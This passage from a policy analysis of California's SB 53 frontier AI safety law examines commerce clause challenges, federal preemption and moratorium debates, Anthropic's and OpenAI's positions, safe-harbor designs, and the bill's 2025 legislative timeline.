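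If a court reached the balancing test, it would ask how heavy the burden was. In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that pork producers could change all their farms, separate the pork meant for California, or leave the California market. Frazier replied that "a pig is a pig", but that a model trained to one state's requirements differs from one trained to another's. Perault and Ramaswamy added that a developer of open models cannot keep them out of a state, because anyone can download them. Companies also cannot easily pass on their costs when many people use AI for free.

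The differences between pork and AI are real, but they matter less for SB 53, which sets no training requirements. Perault and Ramaswamy took their main examples from Colorado's law, the RAISE Act and a California bill on automated decisions. The RAISE Act, as it then stood, could have stopped a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 contains no such ban, and Anthropic, an AI developer that supported it, told legislators that the bill would formalize what many frontier companies already did. By contrast, the dissenters in *Ross* estimated that California's pork law would raise prices by 9.2%, but the law survived.

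Perault and Ramaswamy also doubted that safety paperwork makes anyone safer. They may be right, but a court can strike down a law under *Pike* only if the burden is clearly excessive, so uncertainty about the benefits tends to help the state. In *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), they conceded that judges almost never have the data to compare costs and benefits well.

A challenge to SB 53 on these grounds would therefore probably fail. The doctrine could become more useful to developers if states imposed duties that actually conflicted, because *Ross* left open how courts should treat such laws. Perault and Ramaswamy also mentioned the objection that forcing companies to publish safety information may violate their freedom of speech. They cited recent appeals court decisions against disclosure laws for social media.

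Farlow points out in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"* that Congress could have used its own commerce power to impose the moratorium, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote did not authorize state AI laws, so it does not defeat the constitutional argument, but it makes it politically awkward to ask judges to protect the national market from state laws that the Senate had just declined to suspend.

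### Federal rules first, or a ban on state rules

Opponents of state regulation disagreed about what should replace it, as the companies' requests to the White House in spring 2025 showed. Google proposed a national framework focused on national security, while OpenAI proposed a voluntary one. TechNet wanted a moratorium that would end once national standards existed. Meta asked the government to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal law to override state restrictions on developing models. According to Obsolete, Amazon complained about a growing patchwork but didn't explicitly ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption, though Anthropic belonged to TechNet.

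Frazier and Thierer preferred a uniform national standard but would have accepted a moratorium first. They said Congress could later add light rules, such as minimum transparency standards for some frontier systems, but called these details "secondary" to taking power away from the states. By September, Thierer was asking for federal oversight of frontier models as part of preemption, though he still considered another moratorium an option. Cruz's moratorium included no federal safety rules.

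The arguments for one national rule support Google's position better than Cruz's. A national market may need uniform rules, and federal experts may be better placed to write them, but neither point justifies having no rules. The national security argument is especially hard to reconcile with a bare moratorium. If frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon, it makes little sense to stop states from acting for ten years without having the federal government address the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a moratorium without a federal plan "the worst of both worlds". Haykel also opposed the moratorium but accepted that preemption could in principle spare small companies high compliance costs.

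Supporters of a moratorium replied that general laws would still cover many harms while Congress studied the subject. Frazier and Thierer cited two precedents, neither of which fits well. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and electronic commerce, a much narrower restriction than suspending their AI laws. The 2004 moratorium on regulating commercial human spaceflight restrained federal regulators, not the states.

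### The prediction that California would provoke preemption

Some people also expected state action to backfire. In August, Frazier and Thierer wrote that California's pending bills, SB 53 among them, put the state on a "collision course" with the Trump administration and many members of Congress. Cruz said in September that the moratorium was "not dead at all". Andrew Lokay, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, told The Hill that companies might apply California's rules nationwide to simplify compliance, and that the state's push to regulate could add momentum to preemption. But he saw many obstacles to a moratorium, including divisions among Republicans.

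Lokay's prediction is that a California law with national reach would increase support in Washington for overriding state AI laws. It has no deadline, and it could be right even if Congress fails to override them. A new attempt at preemption would not be enough to confirm it, because the companies had asked for preemption, and the House had passed the moratorium, months before SB 53 reached Newsom's desk. Better evidence would be politicians who had opposed or ignored preemption coming to support it because of SB 53.

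The prediction also leaves open what kind of federal law would follow. Congress could override SB 53 with only a moratorium, or it could replace the act with similar duties nationwide. Anthropic would have had little reason to object to a national version, since it had backed the bill while saying that frontier AI safety was best handled federally.

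## The case for California acting before Congress

SB 53's main supporters and many of its opponents agreed that a federal law would be better than a state law, but they disagreed about what California should do until Congress passed one.

Wiener made the case to the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed the bill. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a colleague asked how the bill could apply to developers outside California. Wiener replied that it covered companies doing business in the state, which as far as he knew included all the leading ones. He said that ideally one federal regulation would apply everywhere, but he did not expect one soon because Congress had "never passed even a basic data privacy law". He thought California could drive the national debate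 because of its size and its role in technology, and that the bill would send "a very, very loud signal around the country". The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

### Why supporters did not want to wait

Wiener made this argument before Congress took up the moratorium. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reported that in 2024, while promoting SB 1047, he said he would love to have "one unified, federal law" on AI safety but that Congress had not come close to passing one.

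Wiener's main evidence was Congress's record on technology. In an October 2025 discussion of SB 53 on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he pointed out that California had passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality in 2018, and that seven years later there was still no federal version of either. Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission had dropped its own net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from adopting theirs, but a court rejected the ban. Wiener compared the ban to Cruz's moratorium.

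He blamed Democrats as well as Republicans, saying that when Democrats last controlled Congress, they passed major laws on infrastructure and climate but hardly any significant regulation of technology. Blackburn, a Republican, had made much the same complaint when she opposed the moratorium.

The comparison with privacy is inexact. Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* noted that California passed its privacy and net neutrality laws years after federal bills on those subjects had failed, but might regulate AI before Washington tried to. Congress had had decades to write a privacy law, while ChatGPT was less than three years old when Wiener testified. To justify acting so early, supporters had to show that waiting for Congress was dangerous as well as probably futile.

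SB 53's sponsors, Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, argued that nobody could enforce the safety promises companies had already made. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that many companies had publicly committed to basic safety testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first legislation to hold them to those commitments. When Wiener added the transparency rules to the bill in July, eight days after the U.S. Senate struck the moratorium, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action urged the state to act "while our national leaders dither", in a press release from Encode AI (2025).

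A group of California Democrats in Congress, led by Representative Doris Matsui, made a related argument against the moratorium in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 5 June 2025. They objected to stopping state laws without any "meaningful federal alternative" and argued that Congress learns from the states (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). Their example was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sharing real or AI-generated intimate images without consent. Congress passed it after several states had spent five years trying to criminalize the practice. The letter did not mention SB 53, so it shows support for the states' freedom to act rather than for this bill.

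Rozenshtein accepted that California had the legal power to pass SB 53 but questioned whether Californians should be the ones to decide. He said that the way a company builds its next frontier model affects people in Minnesota just as much, and that Congress exists to settle such questions. Wiener answered that Congress could take over the subject at any time and had not come close to doing so. This is his strongest argument, because a state law does not stop Congress from legislating later, but if California had waited and Congress had never acted, the companies' promises would have stayed voluntary.

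### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days before the hearing. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). In its statement, Anthropic (2025) agreed that frontier safety was best handled federally "instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but added that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

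The company mainly argued that as models grew more powerful, developers could face increasing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. If the law required disclosure, no company could gain an advantage by disclosing less. A federal law would achieve this, but a California law can come close if every leading developer does business in the state.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so SB 53 would require little new work from it and would make competitors do something similar. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic acknowledged that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. But its support is weak evidence of how hard the bill would be to comply with for a developer without those practices.

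Anthropic wanted later laws to go further than SB 53. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, and it asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. SB 53 gives no agency that power, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

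### Three ways a state law could become national

Wiener did not specify how a signal from California would become a national rule. It could happen in three ways, each with different implications.

Companies might follow California's rule everywhere, the "California effect" that the bill's critics feared. Wiener agreed on the podcast that SB 53 would have national effects. If companies do this, their behavior should change quickly and nationwide without any action by Congress. But SB 53 would still be a state law that only California's Attorney General could enforce, and incident reports would go to an emergency agency in Sacramento.

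Congress might instead copy a rule that a state has already tried, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Matsui's letter. Federal bills would then likely contain recognizable parts of SB 53, such as published frameworks and incident reports, and their sponsors would cite California's experience. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes a bipartisan group of state legislators who called state innovation "often the spark" for federal leadership. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation.

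Evidence takes time to collect, however, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first summary of incidents until January 2027. If Congress copied the act before then, it would not know much about how well the act worked.

The last possibility is that several states pass different laws and the industry asks Congress to replace them with one. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) gives a theory of how this happens, using climate change as its example. State rules can lead both supporters and opponents of regulation to demand federal standards at the same time. Environmentalists and state governments want them so that a few states don't bear the whole cost of solving a shared problem. Businesses want them as protection against the states, a motive the paper calls defensive preemption.

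If this theory is right, demand for a federal law will grow when a second and third state act, and companies will accept federal duties in return for preemption. Requests for preemption alone would not confirm the theory, because OpenAI, Google and others made them in early 2025, before any state had passed a frontier safety law.

This possibility also is in tension with the supporters' usual answer to complaints about a patchwork of state laws. In June 2025 the attorneys general of California and five other states wrote to Senate leaders that such fears were overstated because states build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). Wiener also wanted states to work together to keep their rules consistent. But if other states copied SB 53 closely, companies would have less reason to ask Congress for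 a single rule. The Center for Data Innovation predicted in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) that other states would borrow the idea and change the details, as they had with privacy. It considered the resulting fragmentation harmful, but the same fragmentation would push the industry to seek a single rule from Congress.

### What happened with cars and privacy

California's record on car emissions supports the theory that industry asks for a national rule. In the early 1960s the state set the country's first limits on car emissions because of smog over Los Angeles. The industry opposed the limits and, once they were law, argued that California was a special case that neither the federal government nor other states needed to follow. It called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits a few years later. In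 1965 Congress gave the executive branch the power to write emissions rules, and in 1967 it overrode the states' own rules but gave California the waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry had learned it could tolerate two standards, but not more.

Carmakers were willing to treat California as a separate market, so they did not spread its rule by following it nationwide. Treating the state separately is harder for an AI developer that publishes one framework and sells one model.

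California continued to influence federal policy after 1967. Around 2010, the Obama administration was moving to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles while granting California a waiver to regulate them more strictly, according to *The Future of Environmental Law* (2010). Besides California's example, the administration faced pressure from states and cities that had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to act and had won in the Supreme Court.

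The 2018 privacy law is a much less encouraging precedent. Wiener cited it to show that Congress does not act, but it also shows that a California law may not make Congress act. In the following years, members of Congress wrote general privacy bills, and other states passed privacy laws that differed in scope, definitions and enforcement. Industry would be expected to ask for one national rule under those conditions and get it, but there was still no general federal privacy law when Wiener spoke in October 2025.

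California's own privacy law made a federal one harder to pass. A House committee approved a general privacy bill in 2022, but Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco Democrat who was then Speaker, objected that it did not match the protections Californians already had, and the House never voted on it. Congress had faced a similar dispute over cars in 1967 and resolved it with the waiver. Voters and politicians who value their state's law have a reason to resist a federal replacement, so passing a national law may require a similar compromise.

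SB 53 may follow the same course as state privacy laws, which companies have put up with for years. A company can often satisfy several disclosure laws by meeting the strictest, so AI developers might also put up with state laws for years, unless states impose conflicting duties.

### The danger of a weak national rule

An industry that asks Congress for a single rule usually wants a mild one that states cannot exceed. Vermont's law on genetically modified food led to a federal rule of this kind. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he worried about a "watered-down ineffective law" combined with preemption. Under such a law, California could lose SB 53, get weaker rules in return, and be unable to pass anything stricter.

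The history of nutrition labels shows that this does not have to happen. In the late 1980s, many states were considering rules on food labels, and manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared that the federal rules would be weak, and the first Bush administration was not convinced that preemption was necessary. The administration accepted it after members of Congress wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. Vermont's law was harder to justify because most experts agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this helps explain why Congress preempted it. The risks from frontier AI are disputed, but many leading researchers take them seriously, so Congress would find it harder to dismiss SB 53's purpose.

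California also could not have avoided preemption by doing nothing. The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, when no state had a law on frontier safety and SB 53 did not yet contain its transparency rules. A state with a law in force at least has something to bargain with, as California did in 1967. But how good the bargain is depends on who is in Congress and how much they will accept. When two representatives circulated a draft federal AI bill in June 2026, Ted Lieu of California and two other House Democrats refused to support it as it stood, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026).

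Even a federal law identical to SB 53 could be a weak ceiling, because it would stop any state from requiring the outside audits that legislators removed from the bill in September 2025 or the more detailed disclosures that Anthropic wanted.

Scott Wiener, who won Pelosi's House seat in November 2026, campaigned on federal duties closely modeled on SB 53 and a new federal body to oversee AI safety. He now wants much more than a federal copy of SB 53. After the election he also called for testing and audit requirements and a kill switch, and he opposed broad preemption because states serve as laboratories, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push for federal AI regulation* (2026). *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 3 December he urged Congress to act within 100 days to block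 AI that improves itself, at least until strong safeguards exist, and to limit the computing power used for research and training.

His opposition to broad preemption is hard to reconcile with the single federal regulation he called ideal in September 2025. If states can add to a federal law, companies may still face several sets of rules. Few states might want to add to a strict enough federal law, but that law would have to go well beyond the light disclosure rules Anthropic supported.

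## The case for a state law that accepts federal or international compliance

California could regulate frontier AI and still treat a company as compliant if it met an equivalent standard set federally or internationally. The company would then have one set of rules to follow, and California's own rules would cover developers that met no other standard. This could suit people on both sides, since Wiener and Anthropic also thought a single federal rule would be best, but the two sides disagree about what should count as equivalent.

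### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI proposed its own version of this idea a month before the legislature passed SB 53. On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom a letter headed *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). Lehane asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they either signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. He named one agency, CAISI, with which OpenAI had committed to evaluate its models' capabilities related to national security.

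The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A CAISI agreement has no comparable federal law behind it.

Lehane did not name SB 53, but his proposal would have let companies avoid much of what it required. A company that let CAISI test its models could have counted as compliant without publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents to the state. Lehane also asked only that companies sign, not that they show California they were honoring what they signed. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and committed to work with CAISI, so under its own proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

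He also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers. Most frontier companies other than Meta had signed the Code by early September, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. If California had deemed the signers compliant and exempted small companies, its rules would have applied to very few developers.

Lehane's main reason was duplication. He wrote that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. But if the two are similar, a company that follows the Code has little extra to do for California. The main difference Transformer pointed out is that the Code obliges companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. A safe harbor would therefore have exempted companies from full publication, one of SB 53's main purposes. There are narrower ways to cut paperwork, such as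 the provision in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that lets a developer put the contents of its transparency report in a model card or system card, which many companies publish anyway.

Like Thierer, Lehane cited federal expertise, arguing that national bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do". But SB 53 does not ask California to test models.

Lehane also warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that requires environmental reviews of building projects, and many people blame it for the state's housing shortage. The comparison is weak because SB 53 does not make developers wait for a state review before they release a model. Finally, he argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. This supports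 consistent rules, but it does not show that companies should be able to satisfy them just by signing an agreement.

In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) repeated the request but put the federal agreement ahead of the European code. It also made the familiar argument about a patchwork of state rules.

### The difference between signing and complying

Transformer described the proposal as a "free pass" for companies that followed looser guidelines. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay from about three weeks after the letter, distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Governments harmonize their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but each keeps the power to enforce its own law. Under substitution, complying with one government's framework counts as complying with a second government's, and the second can no longer enforce its rules separately. Lehane used the language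 of harmonization, but the essay is right that he was asking for substitution.

The difference matters most when a company breaks its promises. If OpenAI published a framework under SB 53 and ignored it, California's Attorney General could sue. If OpenAI relied on the Code of Practice instead and ignored that, European regulators could act under the AI Act, but California would have no claim under its own law. *The Safe Harbor Trap* points out that the state would have fewer means of enforcement than the EU kept for itself. European regulators would also have little reason to check a model sold in California but not in Europe.

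A CAISI agreement is an even weaker substitute. The center focuses on national security, and its test results may be classified. A company could take part in every test without publishing anything, and the tests don't protect employees who report dangers.

Voluntary agreements can also change. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the center had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan. By then the center had a new director, Chris Fall. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that his predecessor, Collin Burns, had been forced out after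 four days.

By November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

If California had accepted these agreements as compliance in 2025, federal officials and the companies could have tightened or loosened a developer's obligations under state law without giving the state any say.

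Some critics also doubted that OpenAI wanted federal rules at all. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in Transformer, called the company's position "very disingenuous" because it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Earlier that year, OpenAI had asked the White House for a purely voluntary federal framework, which gives his suspicion some support. The proposal could still be a good idea even if OpenAI made it out of self-interest, and there is a better version of it.

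In that version, California decides what an outside standard must require before compliance with it counts. A company has to meet the standard, not just sign it, and breaks state law if it falls short. If the standard later becomes weaker, California stops accepting it. The company files one report instead of two, and the state keeps its power to sue.

Accepting federal compliance could make federal standards more enforceable. Illinois's SB 315, a frontier safety law signed in July 2026, lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state has designated. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that these can include guidance documents. Federal guidance is often only advisory, but McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains that a developer who falls short of the designated federal standard still violates Illinois law. If a developer chose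 to comply this way, the state could enforce the guidance against it even if federal officials did nothing.

This version would not have given OpenAI what it wanted in August 2025, because there were no federal safety rules for California to accept as equivalent. Federal compliance could have given companies immediate relief only if the state had accepted something less than a law, such as a testing agreement. The Code of Practice was a better candidate because it had detailed requirements and was backed by a binding law. California could have accepted it for particular duties and added its own requirement to publish, but Lehane did not ask for that.

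### Four ways a state law can defer

Legislators can write deference into a state law in at least four ways:

- Under a full safe harbor, one outside commitment satisfies the whole state law. SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would have accepted either a commitment to the EU's safety requirements or an agreement with a federal agency.
- Under duty-by-duty equivalence, an outside rule replaces a state duty only if it covers the same subject and is at least as strict. SB 53 takes this approach to incident reports.
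- Under an expiry clause, the state law stops applying when a federal law arrives. SB 3444 would have ended once federal rules set "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers.
- Under mere consultation, the state or the company has to consider outside standards, but following them does not excuse anyone from a state duty. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

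Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, did nothing else about frontier safety and left state laws alone. With duty-by-duty equivalence, a company could report incidents only to the federal government, but it would still have to publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. With consultation, it would report to both governments. With an expiry clause like the one in SB 3444, the single federal duty might end the whole state law, because the clause required only that the requirements overlap, not that the federal ones be as strong or as broad. With a full safe harbor, a testing agreement would have satisfied the state law even before Congress acted.

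An expiry clause can therefore give up more state law than Congress requires. If Congress set a minimum standard, other states could keep their stricter laws, but a state with this clause would lose its own. Its one advantage is that companies and officials don't have to compare two sets of rules line by line. Duty-by-duty equivalence requires that comparison, which a state agency may do slowly or badly.

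SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), shows how legislators might tighten a full safe harbor. A developer that published a safety protocol, followed it and published a transparency report would not have been liable for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a suitable protocol could also have qualified through an agreement with a federal agency. The developer had to agree to give the agency access to its models, help it evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. The developer also had to certify to the state's Attorney General that the agreement met these conditions.

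These conditions are much more precise than Lehane's "safety-oriented agreement". But the bill did not require a model to do well in the evaluations, and it did not address what would happen if the agreement ended or its terms changed. Read literally, it also treated a developer with such an agreement as having published and followed its protocol, even if the developer had not. OpenAI supported the bill (Tomolia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

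Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which is harder to satisfy by complying with federal rules than SB 53 is. Morrison Foerster explains that a federal regime qualifies only if it covers incident reporting, the reduction of catastrophic risk and independent audits.

### Newsom's signing message

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that California could offer a blueprint for AI policy beyond its borders, especially since there was no comprehensive federal framework or set of national safety standards. The announcement from the Office of Governor Newsom more bluntly cited "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy".

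Newsom accepted part of OpenAI's argument. He wrote that overseeing AI safety "involves joint work with the federal government", particularly on national security. If Congress or the federal government adopted national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California would need to align its law with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. Newsom thought SB 53 already met this obligation by giving companies another way to comply with its incident-reporting rules. Where more was needed, he encouraged the legislature to watch for federal standards and align state law with them, while keeping "the high bar established by SB 53".

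Lehane had asked for much more. Newsom wanted national standards that protect the public at least as well as SB 53 does. He did not mention agreements between a company and an agency, the European code, or any other international framework. He also left most of the alignment to legislators, who would act after seeing the federal rules, whereas Lehane's proposal would have let a company trigger it by signing.

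OpenAI nevertheless welcomed the law. A spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", if the state implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By August 2026, after its own cybersecurity incidents, the company was asking California to add to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A signing message is not law and does not bind the legislature or the next governor. Newsom also did not explain what California should do if the federal standards were weaker than SB 53. A federal ceiling would force the state to relax its rules, but under a federal floor, nothing in his message would require legislators to do so.

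## Whether federal pressure changed the bill's timing and scope

In May 2025, SB 53 was a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July it gained rules on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting, and in September it lost some of its toughest provisions before Newsom signed it. Members of Congress were trying to stop state AI laws for much of that time, but there is little evidence that their efforts caused these changes. The defeat of the proposed federal moratorium on such laws may have affected when Wiener expanded the bill, though the new rules mostly followed the advice of experts Newsom had appointed. The September cuts came out of talks with industry and with Newsom's office.

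### The two calendars

The Sacramento dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which reproduces the legislature's record of the bill.

| Date in 2025 | SB 53 in Sacramento | State AI laws in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March and 8 April | Two Senate committees approve the bill, each by 13–0 | |
| 14 May | | A House committee approves the ten-year moratorium |
| 22 May | | The House passes it, 215–214 |
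| 28 May | The Senate passes SB 53, 37–0 | |
| 17 June | The Working Group publishes its final report | Senators are still arguing over Cruz's broadband version |
| 1 July | The Assembly Judiciary Committee approves the bill, 12–0 | The Senate strikes the moratorium, 99–1 |
| 8 July | Wiener adds the transparency and incident rules | |
| 16 July | The Assembly privacy committee adds audits and penalties | |
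| 23 July | | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 5 September | The Assembly amends the bill for the last time | |
| 10 September | | Cruz introduces the SANDBOX Act |
| 12–13 September | The Assembly passes the bill, 59–7, and the Senate agrees, 29–8 | |
| 16 September | | Baumgartner introduces a five-year moratorium |
| 29 September | Newsom signs the bill | |

The state Senate's floor analysis puts the final Assembly vote at 45 to 7, but the roll call, which its staff did not have, shows 59 to 7. Sources date the final Senate vote to either 12 or 13 September. Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) had reported the vote by 1:31 a.m. California time on Saturday the 13th, so senators probably voted shortly after midnight.

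Nothing in SB 53's schedule suggests that anyone hurried the bill because of Congress, although the state Senate voted on it on 28 May, six days after the U.S. House passed the moratorium. Two committees had approved the bill weeks before the House committee voted on the moratorium. The state Senate Appropriations Committee then held it from 21 April to 23 May, and the full Senate voted five days after the committee released it. California's legislators were following events in Washington, however. On 20 May more than 30 of them, from both parties, wrote to House leaders to object to the moratorium, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

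The moratorium also cannot explain why the bill began so small. In April the state Senate Judiciary Committee described it as a plan for CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers, and *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers* (Miller, 2025) described the version that passed in May in much the same way. AI companies had asked the White House for federal preemption earlier in the year, which might have led a cautious sponsor to keep the bill narrow, but the veto of SB 1047 is a likelier reason. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), from MultiState's newsletter on state legislation, reports that Wiener had stayed mostly quiet on AI safety since the veto, while many people waited for the Working Group's report.

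The unanimous vote is also poor evidence that senators meant to defy Congress. The bill they approved would have created a research cluster and protected whistleblowers, the two parts of the later act most likely to survive the House moratorium. Eight senators voted against the bill once it contained rules for frontier developers.

### Why the bill grew in July

On 8 July Wiener rewrote the bill, adding early versions of the act's rules on safety frameworks (then called safety and security protocols), transparency reports and incident reports. At that stage, incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General. The Working Group had published its final report three weeks earlier, and the U.S. Senate had struck the moratorium one week earlier. Either event could explain the timing.

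Wiener announced the amendments as "building on the Working Group Report's recommendations", in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar. Two months later, at the hearing on 11 September, he said that he had put parts of the group's report into SB 53, according to the CalMatters transcript. He did not mention the moratorium there, even when he complained about Congress's inaction. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the following week, again said that the bill enacted the group's recommendations.

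These statements should be discounted somewhat, because Newsom had appointed the experts and would decide whether to sign the bill, which gave Wiener a good reason to credit them whatever his real motives were. The content of the amendments is stronger evidence of the experts' influence. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July, the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, matched the bill's main provisions to passages in the experts' report. The experts had recommended that companies disclose their models' risks and how they address them, including the results of tests before release. They also recommended an incident reporting system with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and suggested that whistleblower protection might cover dangerous conduct that broke no law. The July text included all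 of these measures. It also let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer from 2027, in line with the experts' advice to make thresholds easy to revise.

The report probably did more to let Wiener return to old ideas than to give him new ones. MultiState had noted that the group's draft closely followed the principles of SB 1047, and it thought the final version "perhaps gave the green light" for a broader bill. That would have helped Wiener, whose last attempt had ended in a veto. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had lobbied against SB 1047, so her name on the report also made it harder for opponents to dismiss the new bill as a repeat of the old one.

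The best evidence that the moratorium mattered comes from the bill's other sponsors. In its press release of 9 July, Encode AI called it significant that the announcement came after the moratorium's "demise". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said in the same release that California should act now, with the federal government inactive and the moratorium just defeated. Encode had spent the previous month and a half organizing five open letters against the moratorium, on behalf of more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. Its staff could now give more time to SB 53 and cite the moratorium's defeat as a victory.

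But Olle was arguing that the legislature should pass the bill, not explaining why Wiener had amended it. The release itself traces the new provisions to the Working Group. Reacting to the Senate vote, State Senator Josh Becker told NOTUS that states must keep their flexibility as long as there was no strong federal standard, an argument that applies to any state AI law. MultiState reported the moratorium's defeat and Wiener's amendments in the same issue without linking them.

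The length of the July text also suggests that work on it began before the Senate vote. It contained a full set of definitions, nine topics that each safety protocol had to cover, rules on what companies could redact, and a procedure for revising the law's scope. It was published a week after the vote, with a national holiday in between. Wiener's staff could have been preparing since March, when the Working Group released a draft report for public comment. Wiener praised that draft and said it showed that policymakers "must act with haste".

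Wiener may have waited until July because he wanted the authority of a final report, or because he preferred not to start a fight over rules he thought Congress was about to suspend. The Assembly's timetable offers a simpler explanation. The Judiciary Committee approved the old version of the bill on 1 July, and the privacy committee, which handles AI policy, heard it on 16 July. The next step was an Appropriations hearing on 20 August, where legislators look mainly at what a bill will cost. If Wiener wanted to use the final report and have the privacy committee examine major new rules that year, he had about a month to introduce them.

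Wiener would most likely have expanded SB 53 that summer even if the moratorium had survived, though the 99–1 Senate vote to remove it probably made it easier to gather support. California could still have enforced the bill by refusing the new broadband money, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, while the moratorium was still before the U.S. Senate. Wiener might have been more cautious than his counterparts in New York, particularly because California's governor had already rejected one bill.

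A dated draft of the amendments could settle much of this. If Wiener's office sent the text to the legislature's lawyers before 1 July with instructions to file it that month, the Senate vote cannot have prompted the expansion. If the text was ready in June and the office held it back until after the vote, the proposed moratorium delayed the bill, but by only a couple of weeks.

### McNerney's call for laws that could withstand Congress

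Some legislators in Sacramento did not think the threat had passed. On 8 July, the day the new text appeared, state Senator Jerry McNerney urged his colleagues to write AI laws that could withstand federal preemption attempts. *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says* (Wu, 2025) reported that McNerney, a Democrat and former member of Congress, told a conference that the moratorium "could come back in different forms". He thought President Trump could get this Congress to do what he wanted.

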